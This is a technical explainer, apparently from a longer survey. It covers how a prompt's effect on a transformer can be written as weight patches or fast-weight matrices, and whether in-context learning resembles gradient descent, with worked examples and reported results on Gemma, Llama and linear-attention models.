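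2. Give W_down a rank-one patch that makes the second RMSNorm produce h* instead of h_C.
3. Change s to remove the remaining error. Here both entries of s become 2.12, since 2.12 × (1.13, −0.85) is (2.4, −1.8) up to rounding.

A rounding error of 0.01 in the second entry now grows to only about 0.02. When the entries of s differ, Lagrange multipliers give the closest vector in step 1. Its k-th entry is g_k s_k / (s_k² − μ), where μ is the only number below every s_k² that makes the root mean square equal 1. A computer can find μ by repeatedly halving an interval.

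Goldwaser and colleagues also tried a simpler variant that multiplies all of s by a single factor. It preserved the output about as well but changed the weights more in total. The stable patch doesn't entirely avoid dividing by small numbers, because its last step divides by the entries of h*, some of which can be small.

### Absorbing the context in the last blocks

The model's final output can match exactly without a patch in every block. Output control allows a patched block to produce any vector, so the early blocks can process the query without the context, using their original weights, and the later blocks can correct the entire difference. In principle, patching only the last block is enough, but the patch then has to correct for the context missing from that block and for everything the context would have changed in the blocks before it.

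Goldwaser and colleagues varied the block at which patching began. Patching the last few blocks was enough for good performance, but patching only the last block reduced accuracy, even with the stable method. One likely reason is that a single block has to make a very large correction, and no later block can repair its rounding errors.

Patching fewer blocks also reduced the total change to the matrices, but under the stable method the change to the scale vectors grew to several orders of magnitude larger than the change to the matrices. The overall change was smallest when patching started early in the model.

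## Can one fixed weight change replace a prompt for every query?

A token-patch works for only one query, and computing it requires running the model on the full prompt. A static patch would be a single weight change that replaces the context for every query, so a user could store it and discard the prompt. In general, no static patch is exact, but approximate ones come close to matching the full prompt on some tasks.

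### A second query needs its own correction

In the running example, W has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Attention outputs a = (3, 4) for the query alone, and the context shifts that output by (1, −2). The minimal patch has rows (−9, −12)/25 and (−6, −8)/25, and it adds the required (−3, −2) to the product Wa.

The same patch can fail for a different query, even when the context stays the same. Suppose attention outputs a₂ = (4, −3) for the new query without the context. The patch adds nothing to the product because a₂ is orthogonal to a. If the context shifts a₂ by (0, 1), the product should change by W(0, 1) = (2, 1), but the patched model misses this change entirely.

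A single matrix can serve both queries if it sends (3, 4) to (−3, −2) and (4, −3) to (2, 1). The two inputs are orthogonal, so the minimal patch for each has no effect on the other, and we can simply add them. The sum is

M = (1/25) [[−1, −18], [−2, −11]],

with the two rows in the inner brackets. For (3, 4) it gives (−75, −50)/25 = (−3, −2), and for (4, −3) it gives (50, 25)/25 = (2, 1).

This matrix has rank two, and no rank-one matrix could replace it. Dherin and colleagues prove that every rank-one patch for a query is that query's correction, written as a column vector, multiplied by some row vector. Two queries can therefore share a rank-one patch only if their corrections are parallel, and (−3, −2) and (2, 1) are not.

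The same reasoning applies to any number n of queries. If their attention outputs are linearly independent, an exact joint patch exists whatever the context does to them. Its rank must be at least the number of linearly independent corrections, which can be as high as n but may be only one if the context pushes every query's product in the same direction.

In two dimensions, once two queries are independent, any third is a linear combination of them. For example, (7, 1) is the sum of (3, 4) and (4, −3), so the joint patch has to add (−3, −2) + (2, 1) = (−1, −1) to its product. If the context requires a different correction, no matrix fits all three queries. A fixed matrix can match the product for every query only if the correction is a linear function of a. There is little reason to expect this from softmax attention, which weights the context's tokens differently for each query.

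Every token that follows the context counts as a query here, so a question of 20 tokens puts 20 conditions on each patched matrix. Innocenti and Achour stack the patches for all positions of a prompt into one tall matrix and find that it still has rank one. This matrix is not a static patch, because all the stacked patches receive the same input and each produces the output for a different position, whereas a static patch has to handle many different inputs.

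### Linear attention turns a context into one matrix

One kind of attention does reduce a context to a fixed matrix. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and weights each token's value v by the raw product of its key k and the query vector q. The context's contribution is then

(k₁ᵀq)v₁ + (k₂ᵀq)v₂ + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q = Sq.

The matrix S is a sum of outer products, one for each context token, and does not depend on the query. Suppose a context has two tokens, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (2, 1) and (0, 3). Then S has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). For q = (1, 2), adding up the weighted values gives 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (2, 7). Sq is also (2, 7), and the two calculations agree for every other q. Once the model has computed S, it can discard the context's tokens, and S stays the same size however long the context was.

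This idea is older than the transformer. In the 1980s, researchers proposed weights that change quickly, but no network in their systems learned how to change them. In 1991 and 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "slow" network that learns by gradient descent to change the "fast" weights of another network as input arrives, for example by adding outer products. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that linear attention performs the same computation as this outer-product method, apart from normalisation. The slow weights are the trained matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and the fast weight matrix is S, which starts at zero and gains vkᵀ with each token.

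In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman (2025) trace the algebra back further, to a 1964 result about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. They also regard "hypernetwork" as a newer name for the central idea of fast weights.

In a linear-attention model, then, the context can literally become a weight matrix that the hardware computes and uses, unlike a token-patch.

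S has a limited capacity. If the keys are orthogonal and have length one, multiplying S by a key returns exactly the value stored with it. A space of D dimensions has room for only D orthogonal keys, so a longer context makes some keys overlap, and looking up one value returns a mixture of several. Schlag and colleagues showed this effect on toy retrieval tasks and proposed a different update. Before storing v under the key k, the model looks up what S already returns for k and adds only a share β of the difference:

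S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

When β is one and k has length one, this is the smallest change that makes S map k to v, and it has the same formula as the minimal token-patch. Irie and Gershman list later designs that build on the basic sum, including Mamba2, which shrinks the old contents of S at every step, and Gated DeltaNet, which combines this shrinking with the correction.

The softmax prevents the reduction to S. It weights each value by an exponential of kᵀq, then divides by a total over all the tokens, including those of the query. Because q cannot be factored out of this formula to leave a fixed matrix like S, the model has to keep every key and value. In return, as Irie and Gershman explain, the softmax lets a model pick out single items sharply from a large memory. The basic linear transformer performs much worse in practice.

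### Why attention's existing weights cannot hold the context

Even with linear attention, S must be stored somewhere if the context is removed. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked whether new key and value weights could store it. For every possible query text, the altered layer would have to produce that text's own key-value matrix plus S, given only the text.

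Their counterexample is a query text made up entirely of zero vectors. Its keys and values are zero whatever the weights are, so the altered layer produces a zero matrix. The target is S, so no weights can produce it unless S is itself zero.

Real tokens are not zero vectors, and Chen and colleagues consider whether restricting the inputs could make the conversion work, but they find no practical restriction. The argument also holds without the zero vector, at least in a layer that ignores word order. Suppose the weight change adds exactly S for each of two query texts. If a user joins the texts, the change adds 2S, because the layer sums over tokens. The correct addition is still S, because the context appears only once.

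Chen and colleagues solve the problem by adding a bias term, a new parameter matrix set equal to S, to the layer's key-value matrix. The layer then gives the right output for every query text, because the running sum starts at S instead of zero. Versions of linear attention that normalise their weights need a second bias for the denominator. If the model encodes relative positions by rotating its keys, the conversion also has to rotate the stored keys so that they appear to come just before the query.

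The method works across a whole stack of layers because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The context comes before the query, so the context tokens' keys and values don't depend on the query at any layer.

Chen and colleagues tested the conversion on linear-attention transformers of several sizes. The relative error in the logits was between about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is rounding error. They also trained a 12-layer model on strings of upper-case and lower-case letters, five of which were triggers. A random letter followed each trigger the first time it appeared, and the same letter followed it every time after that. With the earlier part of the string as context, the model predicted these letters with 99.95% accuracy. Without it, accuracy fell to 2.23%, about the same as guessing among 52 letters. The converted model, which didn't see the context either, scored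 99.95%.

For GPT-2, which uses the softmax, Chen and colleagues could only approximate the conversion. Removing the context changed the logits by 16.56% on their measure of relative error. The added biases reduced this error to 9.17%, recovering a little under half of the context's effect. The biases did preserve some of the context's content. After the researchers converted the sentence "Bill Gates was born at Seattle, Washington", the model continued "He is the CEO of" with "Microsoft". Without the sentence or the conversion, it continued with "European Cryptocurrency Exchange".

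### Do the MLP's weights escape this limit?

Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to this result. They write that a context can be compressed exactly into the MLP's weights, even though this may not be possible for attention weights.

Chen and colleagues require one weight change that works for all query texts, while the theorem gives a different change for each query. If attention's weights could also change with every query, they too could reproduce the context's effect exactly. Without the context, attention multiplies the single query token's vector by a fixed matrix. If that vector is not zero, a rank-one change to the matrix can add any vector to the output, including the missing context vector d.

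The contrast also disappears if both have to work for all queries. A fixed change to the MLP's first matrix can then match the with-context product only if the correction is linear in a, which it generally is not. This does not quite prove that the block's output must differ, because the rest of the MLP can give the same output for different inputs. Dherin and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they point out that the patch depends on the query, than in their comparison with Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had considered putting the context into the feedforward network and expected that an exact conversion could be difficult there.

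Linear attention shows exactly where the dependence on the query comes in. Dherin and colleagues work out the patch for this case as

M = WS(qaᵀ) / |a|².

The product WS is the same for every query, but the remaining factor contains both q and a. It can drop out in a special case. Their example removes the whole context and gives the query token's attention to itself a fixed weight of one. With x as the token's vector, W_Q as the query matrix and W_V as the value matrix, q is then W_Q x and a is W_V x. If W_V is invertible, q equals W_Q W_V⁻¹ a, and the fixed matrix

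M = W S W_Q W_V⁻¹

satisfies Ma = WSq for every x. For one block without residual connections, the MLP's weights can therefore absorb the context exactly. In ordinary linear attention, however, the token's weight on itself is kᵀq, which varies with x. Then a is no longer a linear function of x, and the derivation fails.

### The best fixed patch is a regression

When no exact static patch exists, the natural substitute is the static patch with the smallest error over a sample of queries. Dherin and colleagues tried this on a small scale, and *Transmuting prompts into weights*, by an overlapping team at Google Research, develops it into a method for language models. The team calls the result a "thought patch". Like the exact patch, it has a vector that corrects the path around the MLP and a matrix that corrects the MLP's input.

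Suppose the sample has n queries, with attention outputs a₁, …, aₙ and context vectors d₁, …, dₙ. The vector δ should minimise the sum of the squared distances |δ − dᵢ|². Setting the derivative to zero gives

δ = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / n,

which is the mean difference between running with the context and running without it. Researchers who build steering vectors often compute the same kind of average, although that doesn't settle whether the two share a mechanism.

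The matrix M should minimise the sum of |Maᵢ − Wdᵢ|², which is an ordinary linear regression with the aᵢ as inputs and the corrections Wdᵢ as targets:

1. The derivative of the sum with respect to M is 2Σ(Maᵢ − Wdᵢ)aᵢᵀ.
2. Setting it to zero gives MZ = Σ(Wdᵢ)aᵢᵀ, where Z = Σaᵢaᵢᵀ.
3. If Z is invertible, the only solution is M = (Σ(Wdᵢ)aᵢᵀ)Z⁻¹.

With the queries (3, 4) and (4, −3), Z is 25 times the identity matrix, and the formula returns the earlier joint patch. If we add a third query with attention output (5, 0) and the context shifts it by (1, 0), its correction is also (1, 0). The regression then gives a matrix with rows (0.08, −0.72) and (−0.04, −0.44).

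| Attention output for the query alone | Correction the context requires | Correction the static patch adds |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (−3, −2) | (−2.64, −1.88) |
| (4, −3) | (2, 1) | (2.48, 1.16) |
| (5, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.40, −0.20) |

The patch is now slightly wrong for the first two queries and badly wrong for the third. The vector δ is a cruder approximation because it is the same for every query. It equals (0.67, −0.33), the mean of the three context vectors (1, −2), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

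For a whole model, the team runs each sample twice, once in the original model with the instruction and once in the patched model without it. Both runs include the model's generated answer, so they process the same tokens after the instruction. The algorithm goes through the layers in order. At each layer, it fits a patch to the remaining difference between the runs and applies it before moving to the next. It can take small steps over several rounds and penalize the size of M.

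Gemma has no output bias to hold the shift δ, so a further regression puts it into W_down. The team found that this works well enough without changing the RMSNorm scale, although an exact patch generally needs that change.

### A perfect fit can mean very little

The solution in step 3 is unique only if Z is invertible, which requires the sampled vectors to span the whole space. With fewer samples than dimensions, they can't span it, so the regression has infinitely many solutions. If the samples are linearly independent, every solution fits them perfectly.

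Such a fit would be perfect for any targets. In the two-dimensional example, the joint patch matched both queries exactly, and would have done so even if the context vectors had been random numbers. Testing whether the context's effect was really linear took a third query. The vectors in the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 model have more than a thousand entries. Ten examples of 20 tokens each provide only 200 vectors, so a perfect fit to them is no evidence of how the context affects other queries, which has to be tested on new ones.

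Dherin and colleagues tried a static patch on a single-block transformer trained on linear regression. They fitted the patch to between 1 and 100 queries and tested it on 100 others. With few queries, the patch fitted those queries much better than new ones. The gap narrowed as the sample grew, and with the largest samples the patched output was close to the output with the context present, even on new queries. This is an easy case, though, because it has one block and one simple task. A language model needs far more samples to cover its dimensions.

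### Results on Gemma 3

The Google team tested thought patches on the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They compared the original model, given the full prompt, with the patched model, which was not given the instruction.

| Task | Full prompt | Static patch, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add three one-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Multiply three one-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French word to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
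| Spanish word to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a word in an invented 8-entry dictionary | 100% | 99% |
| The same with 16 entries | 100% | 98% |
| The same with 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

For the arithmetic tasks, the team fitted each patch to ten examples over ten steps and tested it after every step on 20 newly generated problems. The 100% is the best score from those ten tests, not the score at a step chosen beforehand, so it slightly overstates the patch's accuracy. But all five random seeds reached 100%, so the patch clearly conveys which operation to perform.

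The translation figures are harder to interpret because they measure how similar the answers were in meaning to the reference translations, as scored by a language model called BERT. Related but wrong words can also score high, so 92.7% doesn't mean that the patched model translated about 93 words in 100 correctly.

On the country-capital task, which required an exact match, the patch lost 31 percentage points. Missing facts can't explain the drop, because Gemma's weights already store many capitals and the instruction is only to name the capital and add nothing else. The stricter scoring and the smaller sample of five examples might each explain part of it. Even so, the patched model often failed to do what the prompted model did with the same stored knowledge.

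In another test, the instruction was to rewrite a toxic comment in a non-toxic way without changing its meaning. The share of toxic text fell from 90.5% in the original comments to 6.2% with the patch, about the same as the 6.7% with the full prompt. But the patch did somewhat worse at preserving meaning, with a BERT similarity to human-written rewrites of 62.2, compared with 68.1 for the prompt.

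The dictionary test is the most informative about whether the patch can replace the prompt for every query. The context was an invented dictionary, so the model could not have learned its entries in training. The team fitted the patch to questions in three wordings, such as asking for "the value of" an entry, and the table's scores come from questions in those same wordings. They then tested the patch on three new wordings, such as "what is stored in" the dictionary under a given key.

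| Dictionary entries | Same wordings | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

With 32 dictionary entries, rewording the queries cut accuracy by more than half. The patch still did better than guessing, which would be right only about 3% of the time. But a model with the dictionary in its prompt should have little trouble with a simple rewording, so the patch is a poor replacement for the prompt on these queries. The team attributes the drop to overfitting and suggests tuning the penalty on the patch's size.

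For the two largest dictionaries, the team also had to reduce the rank of the fitted matrices to 40 by keeping only their main components. That is still far above rank one, which fits the counting argument that a context requiring many different corrections needs a patch of higher rank.

### Correcting attention's output instead

Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, tested thought patches on other models and on 12 classification tasks, including topic, sentiment and multiple-choice questions. The context was a set of worked examples. They also tested their own static patch, which changes the output projection, the final matrix in each attention layer that combines the attention heads. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 tasks.

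| Model | No examples | Examples in the prompt | Thought patch | Attention patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5% | 78.6% | 70.8% | 80.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 84.7% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 61.0% | 68.5% | 56.2% | 70.4% |

On the two smaller models, the thought patch did worse than no context. Llama's drop came from one task, a set of science questions on which accuracy fell from 87.0% to 45.7%. Over the other 11 tasks, the patched model averaged about 73.1%, slightly above the 72.2% it scored without examples. Qwen's losses were spread over more tasks. Woo and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so another team might get better results from thought patches with careful tuning. Still, these results make it hard to treat the near-perfect scores on Gemma 3 as typical.

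The attention patch also comes from a regression with a penalty on size. For each layer, Woo and colleagues record the combined output of the attention heads without the examples, and the change the examples make to the layer's final output. They fit a matrix and a bias to predict this change from the recorded output, then add both to the output projection. This corrects attention's output before it splits into the path through the MLP and the path around it, so one correction reaches both paths and can vary with the query on each. The method is consistent with Chen and colleagues' impossibility argument, which rules out an exact conversion but not a good approximation.

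When Woo and colleagues kept only the bias on Llama, which adds the same vector for every query, average accuracy was 72.8%, slightly below the score with no examples. With only the matrix, which can add a different vector for each query, it was 80.6%, almost the same as with both. At least on these tasks, nearly all of the useful effect therefore depends on the query, and a linear function captures much of it. Capturing it takes more than the bias and one or two directions, since accuracy rose from 73.0% to 80.7% as the researchers restored the matrix's components in order of size.

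On Llama and Qwen, the attention patch scored higher than the prompt examples it was meant to replace. That is good for a user but isn't evidence of equivalence, because a faithful copy of the prompted model would also reproduce its mistakes. The researchers fitted the patch with 25 labelled examples per class, which gave it additional information, and they also adjusted its overall strength. Across tasks, the gains from the patch and the prompt had correlations between 0.85 and 0.998, depending on the model. This shows that both help on the same tasks, but they could still answer individual questions differently.

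The attention patch also worked for longer answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama scored 51.4% without examples and averaged 70.3% both with the patch and with examples in the prompt. The larger Gemma model gained only about half as much from the patch as from examples. It scored 79.8% without examples, 84.0% with the patch and 88.1% with about 1,000 tokens of examples. For Llama, processing a prompt with 16,000 tokens of examples took 269 times as much computation per question as processing the question alone, while the patch added almost none.

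## Is the implicit update a step of gradient descent?

A token-patch changes a model's weights, as does fine-tuning by gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. In one special linear model, the two changes give the same prediction. For transformers in general, token-patches can be written in the form of gradient steps, but so can any sequence of weight changes. Tests on pretrained language models have found little resemblance between prompting a model with examples and fine-tuning it on them.

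### Two early constructions

The idea is older than the token-patch. Suppose gradient descent trains a linear layer with weight matrix W on the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. Each example changes W by an outer product eᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is the layer's error signal: the direction in which its output should move to reduce the loss, scaled by the learning rate. For a new input x, the trained layer outputs

(W + Σeᵢxᵢᵀ)x = Wx + Σeᵢ(xᵢᵀx).

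The last term is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values and x as the query. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) worked in the opposite direction. They started with attention over the worked examples in a prompt, left out the softmax and a scaling factor, and wrote the examples' contribution as a weight change Σvᵢkᵢᵀ, which is the matrix S that linear attention builds from any context. They called the values "meta-gradients" and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

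The analogy leaves out the error. In gradient descent, eᵢ depends on how wrong the layer was about example i, but in attention vᵢ is just a matrix times the token's vector, and nothing in the algebra makes it an error signal. The same equation holds for a context with no examples in it, such as a recipe.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues chose attention weights that do turn the values into errors. Their task was linear regression, in which a model y = wx has to fit N examples. Each token holds one pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), and attention has no softmax. Starting from w₀, one step of gradient descent on the average squared error changes w by

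Δw = (η/N) Σ(yᵢ − w₀xᵢ)xᵢᵀ,

where η is the learning rate. In the construction, the key and query matrices keep only the x part of each token, the value matrix computes w₀xᵢ − yᵢ, and the output projection multiplies by η/N. After a change of sign at the end, the layer's prediction for a query x is (w₀ + Δw)x.

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the true w is 2. If w₀ is 0 and η/N is 0.1, gradient descent gives Δw = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, and the updated model predicts 3 for x = 3. Attention produces the same prediction without changing any weight. The values are −2 and −4, and the query-key products are 3 and 6, so the weighted sum is −6 − 24 = −30. Multiplying by 0.1 and changing the sign gives 3.

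*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two papers use "gradient descent" for different things. Dai and colleagues describe an implicit change to the transformer's own weights, while von Oswald and colleagues describe a change to w, the weight of a small regression model that the transformer simulates.

### Any sequence of weights has this form

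Dherin and colleagues start from the token-patch. They fix the query and add the context's tokens one at a time. Each partial context has its own patch, so the prompt produces a sequence of matrices W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, where Wᵢ reproduces the effect of the first i tokens. Let aᵢ be attention's output with those i tokens present. The patch formula then gives

Wᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ = W₀(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)a₀ᵀ / |a₀|².

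To turn this into gradient descent, they define Dᵢ = W₀(aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁)a₀ᵀ and the loss

Lᵢ(W) = trace(DᵢᵀW).

This trace is the sum of the products of matching entries of Dᵢ and W, so its gradient with respect to W is Dᵢ. A gradient step of size 1/|a₀|² takes Wᵢ to Wᵢ₊₁.

In the running example, W₀ has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the full context moves attention's output from a₀ = (3, 4) to (4, 2). Suppose the context has two tokens, and the first one alone moves the output to (5, 4). If Wᵢⱼ is the entry of W in row i and column j, the loss for the first token is −6W₁₁ − 8W₁₂. A gradient descent step of size 1/25 on this loss raises W₁₁ by 0.24. The loss for the second token is 15W₁₁ + 20W₁₂ + 6W₂₁ + 8W₂₂, and a step of the same size lowers W₁₁ by 0.60. The total change to W₁₁ is −0.36, the same as in the original patch.

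These losses differ from training losses, which compare a prediction with a correct answer and are smallest when the two agree. The trace loss contains no correct answer and has no minimum, since raising W₁₁ always lowers the first loss further. Writing the loss down also requires knowing aᵢ₊₁, which already determines the next weights.

We can write any sequence of changes as gradient descent in the same way. If Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Gᵢ, then the loss −trace(GᵢᵀW)/h has the gradient −Gᵢ/h, and a step of size h adds exactly Gᵢ. For example, if the temperature w of a room goes from 18 to 21 to 17 degrees, the two changes are gradient descent steps of size one on the losses −3w and then 4w. We therefore can't infer anything about a task from the fact that updates can be written in this form.

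Dherin and colleagues make this point themselves. They treat Dᵢ, which measures how much each new token changes attention's output, as the substance of their result. Dᵢ is meaningful, but the patches already contained it before anyone introduced a loss.

The sequence isn't unique either. In an appendix, Dherin and colleagues remove tokens one at a time from the front of the prompt and absorb each into the weights. Each step now multiplies the current weights by a matrix, and the step size varies. Both sequences end with the right output for the query, but their intermediate weights differ, and their final weights generally do too. The algebra gives no reason to regard either as the path the model actually follows.

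Goldwaser and colleagues extend the trace losses to Llama and Gemma blocks. Their derivation doesn't support their claim that the updates are "not merely algebraic rearrangements", because it gives each weight matrix a linear loss chosen so that the steps add up to the patch they had already found. For the MLP's output matrix, every step also uses the hidden activations produced by the full context, including tokens that come later in the sequence, so the weights partway through generally don't reproduce the output for the partial context. Goldwaser and colleagues concede that their result doesn't imply that a transformer executes this learning algorithm.

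### A case that recovers a least-squares step

With suitable weights, the steps follow the gradient of a real loss. Dherin and colleagues show this for linear attention followed by a single linear layer W = (w₀, −1), which multiplies the x entry of its input by w₀ and subtracts the y entry. The value matrix leaves each token unchanged, the key for example i is −ηxᵢ, and the query token is (x, 0).

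With the same two examples as before, w₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and x = 3, the patch follows in four steps:

1. Without the context, attention outputs a = (3, 0), and the linear layer turns this into 0.
2. The query-key products are −0.3 and −0.6, so the context adds d = −0.3 × (1, 2) − 0.6 × (2, 4) = (−1.5, −3).
3. Multiplying by W = (0, −1) gives Wd = 3.
4. The minimal patch is 3 × (3, 0)/9 = (1, 0).

The patched weights are (1, −1), so w has moved from 0 to 1, as it did under gradient descent. The first example contributes 0.2 to this change and the second 0.8. Both contributions are gradients at w₀, so their sum is a single full-batch step, which uses all the examples at once. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here updates after every example, would compute the second gradient at w = 0.2 and finish at 0.92.

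When x has more than one entry, the patch and the gradient step generally differ. The minimal patch has to point along the query, so it contains only the part of the gradient step in that direction. If the gradient step is (1, 2), the patch is (1, 0) for the query (1, 0) and (0, 2) for the query (0, 1). Each patch gives the right prediction for its own query, but the gradient step does so for both, so it could serve as a static patch in this linear model.

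Dherin and colleagues describe the case as an existence proof that a model with these weights can implement gradient descent. It doesn't show that training leads to such weights.

### Comparing the updates with SGD

Dherin and colleagues therefore also tested a trained model, a one-block transformer that had learned linear regression with two inputs. They computed the patch for contexts of increasing length, and separately fine-tuned the MLP's first matrix by SGD on the same examples, one at a time, with a learning rate tuned for the task. The error on the test query fell similarly under both procedures, and the weight updates stayed closely aligned, measured by cosine similarity. They take this as evidence that the implicit updates amount to learning the task.

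The error curves add little evidence that the implicit update is a step of gradient descent. The patched model's curve is the original model's error as the prompt gets longer. It resembles SGD's curve, but many other methods also improve gradually with more examples.

The alignment is better evidence, since the theorem doesn't require it. But both kinds of update are built from outer products with vectors that attention produces, and those vectors may be similar regardless of what the model has learned. Repeating the comparison on an untrained model would show how much alignment to expect without learning. Dherin and colleagues don't report this control.

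Dherin and colleagues also replaced attention with a recurrent network of comparable size and measured how much each new token changed the patch. As the context grew, the changes shrank smoothly towards zero with attention but stayed erratic with the recurrent network. They offer this as an explanation of why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

The patch formula gives the size of each change as |W₀(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)| / |a₀|, so the experiment measures how far a new token moves the layer's output. Softmax attention takes a weighted average. If it weights 100 tokens about equally, the next token gets about 1% of the weight and can't move the average much. The changes would shrink this way even in a model that had learned nothing. In a recurrent network, the latest token can change the running summary substantially, however long the context. This difference is not evidence of gradient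 descent, though it may well affect how the two models perform.

### What regression experiments can support

The strongest evidence for gradient descent inside a transformer comes from simpler models. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks, with ten inputs and ten examples each. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched their construction of a gradient descent step. Its predictions matched those of gradient descent even when the inputs came from a different range than in training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, in this setting, the weights with the lowest loss implement one gradient step.

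The match with plain gradient descent weakens as the models become more complex. Models with five layers of linear attention beat five steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could equal their performance only with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step and has tuned settings for each layer. Adding softmax and layer normalisation made the match worse.

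*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) studies linear transformers whose layers all share the same weights. With two layers and two inputs, the best weights only rescale the gradient when the context has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotate it when there are 15 or more. So even in linear models, "gradient descent" covers a family of algorithms that training adapts to the task.

It is often impossible to identify a model's algorithm from its behaviour alone. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions, then gave them prompts that switched from one kind to the other. The models' error on the quadratic function grew with the number of linear examples before the switch. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but with diminishing returns.

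A learner that adds up gradients would behave like this, because the early examples stay in the sum. A learner that weighs possible functions by how well they fit the whole prompt would also behave like this, because the training prompts never contained a switch and so gave it no reason to expect one. Rød and colleagues add that they are not making a direct quantitative claim about the largest language models.

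Regression experiments therefore support the claims that a transformer can carry out gradient descent in its forward pass and that training on regression can lead a simple transformer to do so. Language models are trained on ordinary text, so we have to test them directly to find out whether they learn the same algorithm.

### Tests on pretrained language models

Dai and colleagues ran such a test on two GPT-style models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, and six text-classification datasets. They compared prompting with up to 32 examples to fine-tuning on the same examples. To keep the comparison close, they fine-tuned only the attention key and value matrices and trained on each example once, in the order used in the prompt.

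On average, the prompt corrected more than 85% of the test questions that fine-tuning corrected. The two methods changed attention's outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one. The cosine similarity for random changes was about zero.

The 85% figure leaves out the questions that only the prompt corrected. On SST-2, where each question is whether a sentence is positive or negative, the smaller model scored 70.5% with neither method, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt. The two methods must therefore have given different answers to at least 18.8% of the questions.

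Deutch and colleagues found that the cosine measure used by Dai and colleagues can give unrelated changes a positive similarity score. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length one before subtracting the original output z. Suppose two unrelated changes, r and r′, are each √3 times as long as z and orthogonal to it and to each other. Then z + r and z + r′ are both twice as long as z, so after rescaling, the two differences point along r − z and r′ − z. Because both contain −z, their cosine is 1/4, although the cosine between r and r′ is 0. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average score fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

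Deutch and colleagues also repeated the comparison on a model with random weights, which can't learn from its context. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the prompt's effect and the effect of fine-tuning on five of the datasets.

| What the cosine compares | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention's outputs | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Changes in attention's scores | 0.22 | 0.15 |

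Training made no difference to the similarity for attention's outputs, so that similarity can't be a sign of an algorithm the model learned. The trained model did better on attention's scores, though most of its lead came from a single dataset. The result weakens Dai and colleagues' evidence but, as Deutch and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't rule out a looser connection. Their measures assume that every layer takes its own gradient step.

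In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared the whole output distributions produced by prompting and fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B prompts of one to eight examples and fine-tuned copies of it on the same examples. In some copies they updated every weight, and in others only the value matrix of one layer, where earlier work suggested that a simulated model might be located. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the ten most probable tokens less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did.

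Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues describe 69% as comparable to what a prompt achieves with a few examples.

These copies were trained on their few examples 200 times, which can cause overfitting. The results are good evidence that prompting differs from ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against the idea that prompting implicitly performs one or two steps of gradient descent.

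Shen and colleagues also object that a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples, while a full-batch step can't, because it adds up the gradients of all the examples. When they put eight examples in ten different orders, LLaMA's output probabilities varied much more under prompting than after training with full-batch gradient descent, SGD or Adam (a common refinement of SGD).

Deutch and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues trained on one example at a time, so order could matter in their training too. The tests with SGD and Adam don't fully resolve this, because Shen and colleagues measured the effect of order only after every 20 passes through the data, and the effect fades as training continues. The argument from order does apply to the least-squares case of Dherin and colleagues, which gives the same sum in any order. It doesn't apply to their trace losses, but only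 because those losses fit whatever the model does.

A third objection is that the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would make more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices zero, while Shen and colleagues found far fewer entries close to zero. This objection is less persuasive because the construction fixes only certain products of matrices. Rotating the coordinates in which a model stores its vectors would fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

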